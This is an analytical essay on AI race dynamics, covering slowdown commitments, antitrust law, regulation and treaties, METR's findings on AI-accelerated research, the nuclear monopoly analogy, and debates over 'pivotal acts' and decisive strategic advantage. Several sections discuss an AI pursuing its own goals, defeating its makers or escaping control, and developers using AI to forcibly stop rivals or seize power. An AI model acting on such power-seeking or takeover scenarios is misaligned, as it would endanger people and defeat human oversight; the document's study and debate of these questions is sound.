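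A conditional commitment can be worthwhile despite some undetected cheating. In the invented case, if B signs and then cheats successfully with probability *x*, the risk is 2(1 − *x*) + 15*x* = 2 + 13*x* per cent. This is below the 10% risk from hurrying as long as *x* is less than about 62%. Inspectors only have to keep *x* below that level, although A would want it much lower if it also feared what B would do with a victory.

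### Why competitors can't simply agree

American law treats agreements between competitors to hold back output or new products as possible cartels. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In the 1970s an engineers' association banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, because the law doesn't allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful.

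Agreements between competitors to slow down warrant suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to delay the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting the allegation. A slowdown agreement between AI companies could similarly delay something the public needs, while their executives describe the delay as prudent.

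Even a public offer can be legally risky. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission charged the truck-rental company U-Haul with inviting a rival to collude, partly because of its chairman's comments on an investor call about raising prices if the rival followed. An announcement that "we will slow down if you do" has the same form, although an agency might judge a safety measure differently from a price rise.

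Companies still have several lawful options. Each can decide for itself after watching the others, as long as they have no agreement. They can jointly lobby for a law that would slow them all. The government can also sponsor an agreement. During the pandemic, it used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate with protection from antitrust suits. Congress could create a narrower exemption for AI safety, with officials present at the meetings and a ban on discussing prices or customers.

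Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. An executive who says the law prevents a joint slowdown is therefore partly right, but that is a reason for the company to ask for an exemption or a new law, and an adviser can check whether it has. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, quoted by Curi and colleagues, points out that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite.

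### How governments could bind everyone

A law avoids the antitrust problem because companies don't have to make an agreement with each other. Carlsmith is more optimistic about national regulation than about treaties, since governments already have the authority to enforce it. He thinks a company risking every human life should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as the one required for a nuclear plant or an airliner, and have a neutral party certify it. Current proposals differ greatly in whom they would bind and what they would limit.

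| Route | Whom it covers | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies that volunteered | Nothing about speed; it concerns internal controls and audits |
| Amodei's waiting period, proposed November 2026 | Frontier developers under American law | Use of a new model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days |
| US–China dialogue, announced September 2026 | The two governments | Nothing so far; it provides for talks and incident reports |
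| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | States that join, led by the United States and China | Large training runs and some research |

The Associated Press reported that the companies in the White House Accord would use an external auditor and set up a board committee. No court can enforce these commitments. The accord could still help with a later agreement by getting companies used to outside inspection, but it gives no company a reason to believe that its rivals will slow down.

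Amodei's proposed law would go further by requiring risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models and letting the government block models it finds unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The Associated Press reports that the law would also bar companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Freedom Bunker adds that an agency could extend the waiting period. Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, had already argued that requiring companies to publish their safety practices was no longer enough.

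Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimates how much time the waiting period would add by imagining six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. Anthropic's own 14-day rule would add at most 84 days in total, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. A wait of 60 to 90 days per generation would add 360 to 540 days, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

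But a delay of that length could use up the whole American lead over China, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months or less. The delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Lifland projected that the 14-day rule would set Anthropic back two to four weeks. If the delay grows in proportion, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back roughly two to six months. Chinese developers who learn from American models would also slow down somewhat. So the United States might stay ahead under the law, but the law would be much easier to defend if China took part.

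Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled that out in September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A conditional offer would test his claim with little risk. If the United States proposed a verified slowdown and China refused or blocked inspections, American companies could carry on as before. After the summit that month, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and further talks with China. Neither limits what anyone trains, but officials who have exchanged reports about real incidents may find it easier to agree on a danger and how to measure it.

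OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, also from September, proposes common measurements and incident reports that link national and international standards. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that this shouldn't be left to one group of countries. It calls for a United Nations process on verification, a leading role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks, and a body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. More members would make such a body more legitimate but slower to create.

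The treaty that Scher and others drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most detailed attempt to bind everyone. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is usually estimated to have used, and require owners to put any cluster larger than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

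Sixteen H100s, each completing about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A secret cluster of 1,000 could do it in a month, and a satellite might easily miss it because it would use less than two megawatts. The treaty therefore depends on finding chips that already exist as well as tracking new ones. Scher and his colleagues believed their plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they acknowledged that better AI methods could weaken it and that governments lacked the political will to adopt it. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, but other countries would still be free to build it.

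### When restraint helps and when it backfires

Carlsmith argues for restraint first because safety work takes time, and a race may not leave enough of it. In his view, someone who accepts that survival may require a slowdown, but rules one out, is in effect planning to die if one proves necessary. He wants governments and companies to "build the brakes" now so that they can slow down if they get stronger evidence of danger. Even a brief slowdown could help if researchers used the time well. He therefore objects to schemes that stop nearly all AI research, since they may stop safety work too.

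Carlsmith worries most about international restraint. A badly designed agreement could give an advantage to authoritarian states that cheat. It could also concentrate power, because whoever enforces it would need to know about every large AI project in the world and be able to stop any of them. Clumsy rules might provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Carlsmith supports trying anyway, but he accepts that the trade-offs could make every available form of restraint a bad idea, even while AI still poses a serious risk.

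Some critics think pacing mainly protects the companies that propose it. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says the word "frontier" "functions like a moat". Established companies can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than newcomers, so the complaint is plausible for audits and reporting rules. It applies less clearly to the waiting period, because Anthropic applies its own version only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied that wording, a follower with a slightly weaker model would not have to wait, and the leader would bear most of the burden. A law could also exempt small developers until they use as much computing power as the leaders.

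Delay harms people who need the benefits of AI soon. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and about 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths. A year's delay would then lead to 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. In a world of 8.2 billion people, reducing the chance of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points would save as many lives in expectation. By that standard, a year's delay that reduces the risk from 10% to 9% is well worth it, but one that merely postpones the same risk is a very serious mistake. The parties should therefore decide what safety work to do during a delay before they agree on its length.

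Stronger enforcement increases the danger of concentrated power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A government might use safety inspections to steal a rival's methods, favour friendly companies or keep the most powerful systems for itself. Public criteria, appeals to a court and inspectors from several countries would make these abuses harder. Carlsmith also mentions building data centres so that they are vulnerable to attack if cooperation breaks down. Each side could then stop the other without handing that power to a central authority, but both would face the risk of an attack made by mistake.

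## Whether a safe developer could stop the others

If B turns down every deal, A can still rely on the fifth premise, that whoever arrives first can protect the world from later systems. Finishing first isn't enough, because if A's safe system only answers customers' questions, B can complete its own as planned. A therefore has to explain how its system, finished only three months before B's, would stop B from finishing or limit the harm B's system could do.

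### Defence, influence and force

A safe system might limit the damage that unsafe ones do (defence), change what other developers build (influence), or stop them from building unsafe systems (force).

| | What the safe system must be able to do | How long the protection must last | If attack is easier than defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Find flaws before attackers do, strengthen the systems that matter, and counter attacks | As long as anyone can build a dangerous system | It fails unless the defenders have far greater resources |
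| Influence | Produce convincing evidence of danger, and safety methods or tools that rivals are willing to adopt | Until every developer works safely, including new ones | One developer who refuses can do great harm |
| Force | Find every dangerous project and disable it without starting a war | Until something else removes the danger | Disabling projects is easier, but so is retaliation, and missing one project may be fatal |

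Defence works better in some fields than in others. Once somebody has repaired a flaw in a program, every user can install the repair. That helps defenders in the long run, although hospitals and power companies may take months to install it. In biology, an attacker needs only one dangerous germ, while defenders have to get vaccines or protective equipment to billions of people. Even excellent software security is therefore little help against an attacker who can choose biology instead.

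In the invented case, suppose A's ordinary system, if it works, removes a share *d* of the danger from B's. If the systems otherwise add independent risks, the total risk from hurrying is (23.5 − 13.5*d*)%. The total risk from waiting is 16.7%, because A's safer system arrives too late to protect anyone from B's. Hurrying is better only if A's system removes more than about half of the danger from B's within three months. The protection also has to hold against C and everyone after C. Defences with a 2% chance of failing each year have a 45% chance of failing at least once in 30 years.

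In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes how a careful developer could combine defence with influence. He compares AI developers to people racing across a minefield where one person's misstep can kill everybody. A careful runner can find a safe path, show it to the others and warn them about the mines. A developer can do the same by sharing safety methods and evidence of danger, and can also quickly put safe systems to work on defence. He also wants somebody to watch for dangerous projects and stop them, which may eventually require force.

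Influencing B takes the least power, because A's system doesn't have to be stronger than B's, but it has to change B's plans before B finishes. If A hurries and its system then finds a way for B to build the safer design without delay, the total risk is 11.8% when B agrees and 23.5% when B refuses. Hurrying is better than waiting only if the chance that B agrees is above about 58%.

Force is the most demanding of the three. A company has no army, and its own government could seize its data centres, so a plan to stop other developers by force would almost certainly need a state's support.

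### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed how one project could gain that much power. He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. He argued that whether a project gains one depends largely on how its lead compares with the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technology races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader could finish it before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, several projects would probably go through it together. For a takeoff of months or a few years, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

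Bostrom also distinguished having such an advantage from using it. Human leaders may be unsure how strong they are, disagree among themselves, or decide that domination isn't worth the risk. An AI pursuing its own goals might not hesitate for any of these reasons. The fifth premise requires people to have the advantage, recognise it in time and agree to act on it.

Nuclear weapons are an obvious obstacle to stopping rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart such methods even if a superintelligence used them. Arithmetic supports his caution. An attacker with a 99% chance of disabling each of 200 launchers has only a 13%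 chance of disabling them all, if the chances are independent. Other analysts expect spies to steal the leader's methods before the leader can make much use of its advantage.

Rendall and colleagues add that a state may act on its fear of a first strike even if the fear is unjustified. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could each expect to win the same war. A lead too small to stop B might therefore still frighten B's government into attacking.

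### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Yudkowsky uses the term *pivotal act* for an action that greatly improves humanity's chances of coming through safely. In this debate, it usually means using powerful AI to remove the danger that others will build an unsafe system. In "AGI Ruin" (2022), he argues that the first people with sufficiently powerful AI will have to perform some such act, because others will soon have it too. His usual example is destroying advanced AI chips everywhere. He says he wouldn't actually do this, and uses it to show the scale of act he thinks is necessary.

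He then claims that no *weak* pivotal act exists. Such an act would have to meet three conditions:

- the AI that carries it out is too weak to be dangerous,
- the act is strong enough to stop any other AI from destroying the world a year later, and
- people can't already do it without the AI.

Yudkowsky says nobody he knows has found an act like this, and he sees no reason one should exist. An AI able to defeat every other project in the world might also be able to defeat its makers. If he is right, any system strong enough to protect people would be one that A doesn't know how to make safe.

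One weakness in his claim is that a failed search by a fairly small community can't show that there is nothing to find. Another is that a system may be powerful in one field and weak in others. Yudkowsky himself has described an AI that isn't allowed to model human minds in detail but designs equipment for copying the brains of fifty researchers into computers. The copies would think 10,000 times as fast as the originals, giving them about 27 years of thinking time a day. They might still fail to make AI safe, but rivals would no longer be rushing them. This is far beyond present technology, and it is unclear whether anyone could keep an AI that good at engineering from learning how people think.

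Many smaller changes might also together do what no single act could. Better computer security, chip tracking and inspections could each remove part of the danger, with different institutions responsible for each. Yudkowsky objects that such proposals sound gentle only while they are vague. Their supporters have to say what would happen to a country that refuses inspections, and the answer may be force. That demand is reasonable, and it applies equally to a developer who promises to protect the world by finishing first.

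His third condition also excludes AI that could protect people by persuading governments to act. Governments could restrict advanced chips today without help from AI, but most don't want to. An AI that produced persuasive evidence of danger might change their minds, but this wouldn't be a weak pivotal act by his definition, because people could already impose the restrictions.

Even a successful pivotal act would remove only the pressure from rivals. The developer would still have to guard its system against theft, settle who controls it, and respond to people who want its benefits immediately.

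### What a lead of months is worth

Suppose capability doubles every *T* months. A leader who is *L* months ahead then has 2^(*L*/*T*) times the follower's capability.

| Doubling time | A's 3-month lead over B | A's 9-month lead over C |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 22.6 times |

When progress is faster, a lead of the same number of months puts the leader further ahead. But these factors compare scores on a measure that may be a poor guide to power. One common measure is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A model that handles tasks 2.8 times as long doesn't give its owner 2.8 times as many chips, factories or allies. A factor of 1.7 could be decisive if only a model above a certain level can find some crucial flaw, while a factor of 22.6 may be of little use within nine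 months if the plan depends on building equipment in large numbers.

A's lead also depends on whether B speeds up. Suppose A starts three months ahead, and its research then becomes twice as fast while B's stays the same. After a year, A has made 24 months of progress at the old rate and B has made 12, so B needs 15 months to reach A's level instead of 3. But if any developer with a sufficiently capable model gets the same boost, B's research doubles in speed three months after A's. A is then ahead by six months of progress at the old rate, which B can now cover in three. The lead is still three months, although it contains twice as much progress.

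### Whether AI now speeds up AI research

A developer's lead could keep widening if its AI improves its own successors and rivals can't do the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) examines when such self-improvement would keep accelerating progress even if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing. Automating AI research doesn't guarantee this, because each discovery may make the next one harder, or automated researchers may have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

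In their main calculation, progress becomes self-sustaining when

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

Efficiency here means how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. The paper estimates that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the return to research is about 1. It puts the last term at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

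Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives a feedback strength of about 0.59. A 1% increase in research effort would then eventually raise efficiency by 1 + 0.59 + 0.34 + …, or about 2.4%. The feedback is strong, but each round is smaller than the last, and the rounds would stop shrinking only if the figure rose from 9% to about 15%.

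The 9% is a rough estimate based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and the paper finds evidence that the true figure has been rising. The 15% threshold could also be wrong. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding help grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing faster than the calculation assumes. If effort were growing twice as fast as assumed, with the same progress in efficiency, the threshold would be about 31%.

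A self-sustaining acceleration can also stop. Suppose two steps in training each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. The paper calls such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

The paper also distinguishes *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful across the economy. AI may improve much more at work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, than at other work. A developer could then pull far ahead in AI research while gaining little ability to make vaccines, run factories or handle a diplomatic crisis, so the distinction is very important for the fifth premise.

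METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which gave it more direct evidence of how fast research is moving. It found that the pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, according to details quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true multiple of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

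METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. METR thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It also saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and it wasn't confident in this finding.

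According to Lorica, estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other laboratories' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

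Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read it. The finding still deserves weight because METR saw the evidence and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

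METR's result is compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, because AI can double the pace of research without making the acceleration self-sustaining. People still do much of the work. The Straits Times reported that Amodei said in November that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention, but might soon.

These findings don't show that Anthropic's lead is growing, because METR examined only one company and its rivals also use AI in their research. Anthropic seems to think that others could copy its gains. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If a published description could help rivals that much, the lead could also shrink quickly through a spy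 or a departing employee.

B might also underestimate A's lead if it relies on A's products and public reports. thezvi points out that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. METR also found that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

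Full automation of AI research could speed up progress much more. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimated that if it set off an explosion in software progress, there would be about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. At three times the old speed, A's three-month lead would equal nine months of progress at the old speed, and at ten times, it would equal two and a half years. That could be decisive if better software is enough to stop B, but software alone doesn't produce more factories or weapons.

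### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing faster than everyone else. Davidson explores this in Forethought's *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). If two economies grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between them stays constant. But once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a larger economy can build more of them, and its growth rate may rise as it expands, which could turn a modest lead into an enormous one.

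Suppose one economy is twice the size of another, and each has a percentage growth rate proportional to its size. By the time the larger economy has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown by only 82%, and the larger is 11 times its size. Davidson argues that a leading country might eventually produce almost all of the world's output this way. It might also be the first to claim the energy and materials available in space.

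To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader has to stop its technology from spreading and have enough energy, minerals and factories to keep growing. Selling AI services abroad would bring in money but also help other countries grow. Rivals would probably notice the trend while they were still strong enough to respond, and might threaten war or demand a share. Outgrowing them would also take years, so the possibility doesn't support the claim that A has to hurry now to stop a system that B will finish in three months. It is more relevant to governments, because it suggests that a lead in AI could determine the balance of power long after the race ends.

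### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That four-year lead is a good test of whether being first lets a country stop the others.

The United States tried to prevent a Soviet bomb by working with Britain to buy up as much of the world's uranium as possible. General Groves thought a shortage of good ore would hold the Soviets back for many years, but they found enough in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe they occupied. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, also passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it.

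The American government also proposed international control. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with mining. It would inspect all countries, and no state could use its veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban atomic weapons first, destroy all existing bombs within three months, and set up controls afterwards. It also objected to losing its veto. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it stalled in the Security Council. Each side feared being exposed during the transition, because the American plan let the United States keep its bombs until the end, while the Soviet plan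 required it to disarm before it could trust the inspections.

Some people proposed using force. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country it wasn't firmly allied with make atomic weapons, and would destroy the capacity of any such country that tried. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviets with war unless they accepted international control, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive attack. Truman's government never adopted such a policy, and Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950.

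It isn't clear that force would have worked anyway. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. It stored them in pieces, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. Its planners had poor maps of the Soviet Union and little idea where the atomic plants were. The country had also sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected about 2.7 million deaths but did not believe the attack alone would make the Soviet Union surrender.

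The nuclear monopoly didn't even give the United States much power to coerce. The Soviets blockaded West Berlin for almost a year from June 1948, before they had an atomic bomb. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but most or all of them couldn't carry atomic weapons.

American intelligence also misjudged how much time was left. In 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Turning the technical lead into an arsenal large enough for a major attack took the United States roughly as long as the lead lasted.

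AI might make that conversion faster. Unlike a bomb, a powerful AI might help search for hidden factories, plan an operation or design a better bomb. But A's lead over B is 3 months, compared with 49 for the United States, and B already knows most of what A knows. A might also lose control of its system while using it against B, a danger the Americans never faced with their bombs. Anyone who expects A to do better than the United States should be able to say which of the American obstacles AI would remove, and whether it could do so before month 3.

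## Whether a developer should seek the power to stop others

Even if A could overcome the obstacles the Americans faced in the 1940s, it would still have to decide whether to try. People who think AI is very dangerous disagree about whether A should, partly because even a failed attempt has effects.

### The case for seeking it

The case is strongest if developers are certain to keep building unsafe systems and nobody can negotiate an end to it. Suppose ten more developers eventually build systems like B's, each with an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

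Now suppose A builds its ordinary system, with its 10% risk of catastrophe, and uses it to stop the other ten developers. Even with a 20% chance that A's leaders then become tyrants, the chance of avoiding both catastrophe and tyranny is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If a failed attempt leaves the other developers no more dangerous than before, trying is better than standing aside as long as A has more than about a 4% chance of stopping them. On these numbers, a developer that refuses the power avoids blame itself but leaves everyone else in more danger.

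Yudkowsky made this case for a single project in *AGI Ruin*. He predicted that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Even if all the powerful developers held back, weaker ones would eventually gain that ability because chips and algorithms would keep improving. He thinks a harmless AI that can't stop anyone is no more useful than a sponge. He is so pessimistic that he would accept an AI that can stop the others even if it had a slightly less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

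In 2024, Aschenbrenner and Amodei argued that states should seek the power to stop others. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He wanted the United States to build up a lead and spend part of it on safety. As Rendall and colleagues describe the plan, the United States would then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

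Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the coalition's adversaries would become isolated and eventually prefer to accept the same offer. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the moment when democracy seemed to have won the Cold War.

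Both men assume that a democracy would enforce the rules better than a dictatorship. That is reasonable, since elections, courts and a free press give people some chance of correcting a bad enforcer. Most people also accept force against dangerous private projects. Hardly anyone would object if a government sent soldiers to close a factory where a company was building a nuclear weapon. Someone who thinks an unsafe superintelligence is more dangerous than a bomb can't easily object to force as such. The harder questions are who should use it, on whose authority, and whether seeking the power to use it makes the danger worse.

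Yudkowsky has since changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about who should do the enforcing. He now wants states to act together under a treaty, instead of leaving the job to whoever wins the race. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called on governments to shut down all large training runs and track every chip sold, with no exceptions for their own militaries. He still relied on force, and wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He and Nate Soares ask for a strictly enforced international ban in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

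Amodei has become more worried about the winners of the AI race. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he listed AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power. By September he also wanted democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund named after his essay, which remains the fullest statement of his view.

### What the plan does to rivals and staff

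The AI researcher Andrew Critch published two posts in 2022 criticizing developers who intend to perform a pivotal act. He accepts that unsafe AI could kill everyone and that one of the remaining projects will probably build it if the world lets them all continue. But he thinks a developer that plans to shut the others down by force does harm years before it can carry out the plan.

Some of the harm comes from how rivals react. Staff move between companies, so the plan would leak, and competitors would fear for their property and perhaps their lives. They would hurry to develop powerful AI first, possibly to carry out a pivotal act of their own. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, hostility of this kind makes even the leader take more risks. In the invented case, B had a reason to wait for A's safer system only if it didn't much mind A winning. B would lose that reason if it expected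 A's success to put it out of business.

The same effect weakens the earlier argument for trying. Suppose A's bid for power frightens the other ten developers into cutting corners on safety, so that each of their systems carries a 20% risk rather than 15%. A would then need at least a 16% chance of being able to stop them, rather than 4%, to justify the attempt.

Critch also expects trouble inside the company. It would have to recruit people willing to break into other companies' computers or destroy their equipment. He expects such people to distrust outsiders and, as the team grows, one another. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), the second of the posts, he adds that a chief executive would have to worry about one of them leaving with the AI on a thumb drive to pursue their own idea of the greater good. And after years of preparing to save the world, the team might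 act rashly as soon as it could, for fear that somebody would stop it.

Critch presents these as predictions and gives little evidence for them, but OpenAI's early history supports one of them, because the prospect of so much power made its founders distrust one another long before they had anything like it. In September 2017, while the founders were arguing over who would control the company, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk about their shared fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" at Google. He said it was therefore a bad idea to structure OpenAI so that Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk left the board five months later. The example is an imperfect match, since the founders also disagreed about money and strategy, and nobody was planning to attack Google.

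### Whether many actors could do it together

Critch thinks the argument for pivotal acts also contains a plain mistake. Even if somebody has to stop the other projects, it doesn't follow that the first developer has to do it with its own AI. Before any company has an AI that could stop the others, it will probably have AIs that can do surprising and worrying things. It can show these AIs to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and those people can help regulate the field.

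The events of 2026 partly support this, but they also suggest that frightening demonstrations attract attention much faster than they lead to enforcement. After AI models broke into other organisations' computers, employees, executives and governments all took the danger more seriously. But this led only to a voluntary accord and talks with China, neither of which gives anyone the power to stop a dangerous project.

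Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses that don't require a nuclear explosion, but he objects to AI companies planning to build these weapons themselves. Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounded obviously impossible in real life. He suggested that Critch first get governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which should be far easier.

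The second post proposes a *pivotal process*, in which many people and institutions each make part of a change that is large enough to put humanity on a safer path. Critch's example is an "AI immune system" that would make the internet much more secure and use a network of pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed the emitters and installed them in their own territories. Critch doesn't claim that humanity will manage such a process, but he considers it safer because the world would change a piece at a time, and easier because nobody would have to fear that one group was about to remake the world.

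Replies to the post focused on the example. Yudkowsky thought the example sounded gentle only because it was vague, and asked who would control the emitters. Another commenter compared a device that fires automatically to a missile, and wondered what would happen if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. A third pointed out that software able to recognise rogue AIs would have to be complex and frequently updated, so a clever enough AI could probably hack it.

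These are good objections to the immune system, and they show that sharing force among many people doesn't make it gentle. But sharing it does change who can misuse it. If ten countries each control their own emitters, no single government can use the whole network against its enemies. However, each country can also fail to act. If each is 95% likely to use its emitters when it should, the chance that all ten do is about 60%.

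One defender of pivotal acts distinguished between a project that is unlikely to *cause* a disaster and one that is unlikely to be *followed* by a disaster. Early in the Covid pandemic, American regulators blocked many tests that might have been faulty. This prevented some harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a careful developer could avoid every drastic step, and a careless one could still destroy the world.

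The comment *Pivotal acts means something specific* argues that general rules such as "heroism never makes a big difference in real life" are weak evidence about something as new as AI. This is fair, but AI's newness is no reason to expect heroism to work either. A sceptic in the same debate complained that people who look for one decisive act overlook smaller changes, such as a process that would probably persuade a fifth of developers each year to take safety seriously.

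Such changes could be better than a bid for power even if some danger remained. In the earlier calculation, the bid gave at best a 72% chance of avoiding both catastrophe and tyranny. If shared safety methods, inspections and regulation could lower the risk from each of the ten systems from 15% to 3%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be about 74%, and nobody would be in a position to rule the others. Anyone who favours this route should explain how such a large reduction in risk could be achieved, and a developer who seeks the power to stop others has to explain why it couldn't be.

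### The Manhattan Trap

The same dispute arises between states. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the proposal that the United States should race to build superintelligence as it once raced to build the atomic bomb. They accept the proposal's main assumptions for the sake of argument, namely that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing disastrous, because the United States would have to avoid a war, keep control of its system and preserve its democracy.

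War comes first. If China's leaders believed that an American project would soon leave them defenceless, they would have a reason to attack its data centres before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States might avoid this:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. But then, they argue, the United States has no reason to race.
- The United States hides its project. They think such a project would be too large to hide.
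- China thinks it can win the race itself. In that case, the race is so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety.

Spies make the problem worse. If they can steal the American work, the lead disappears. If they can't, China has more reason to attack.

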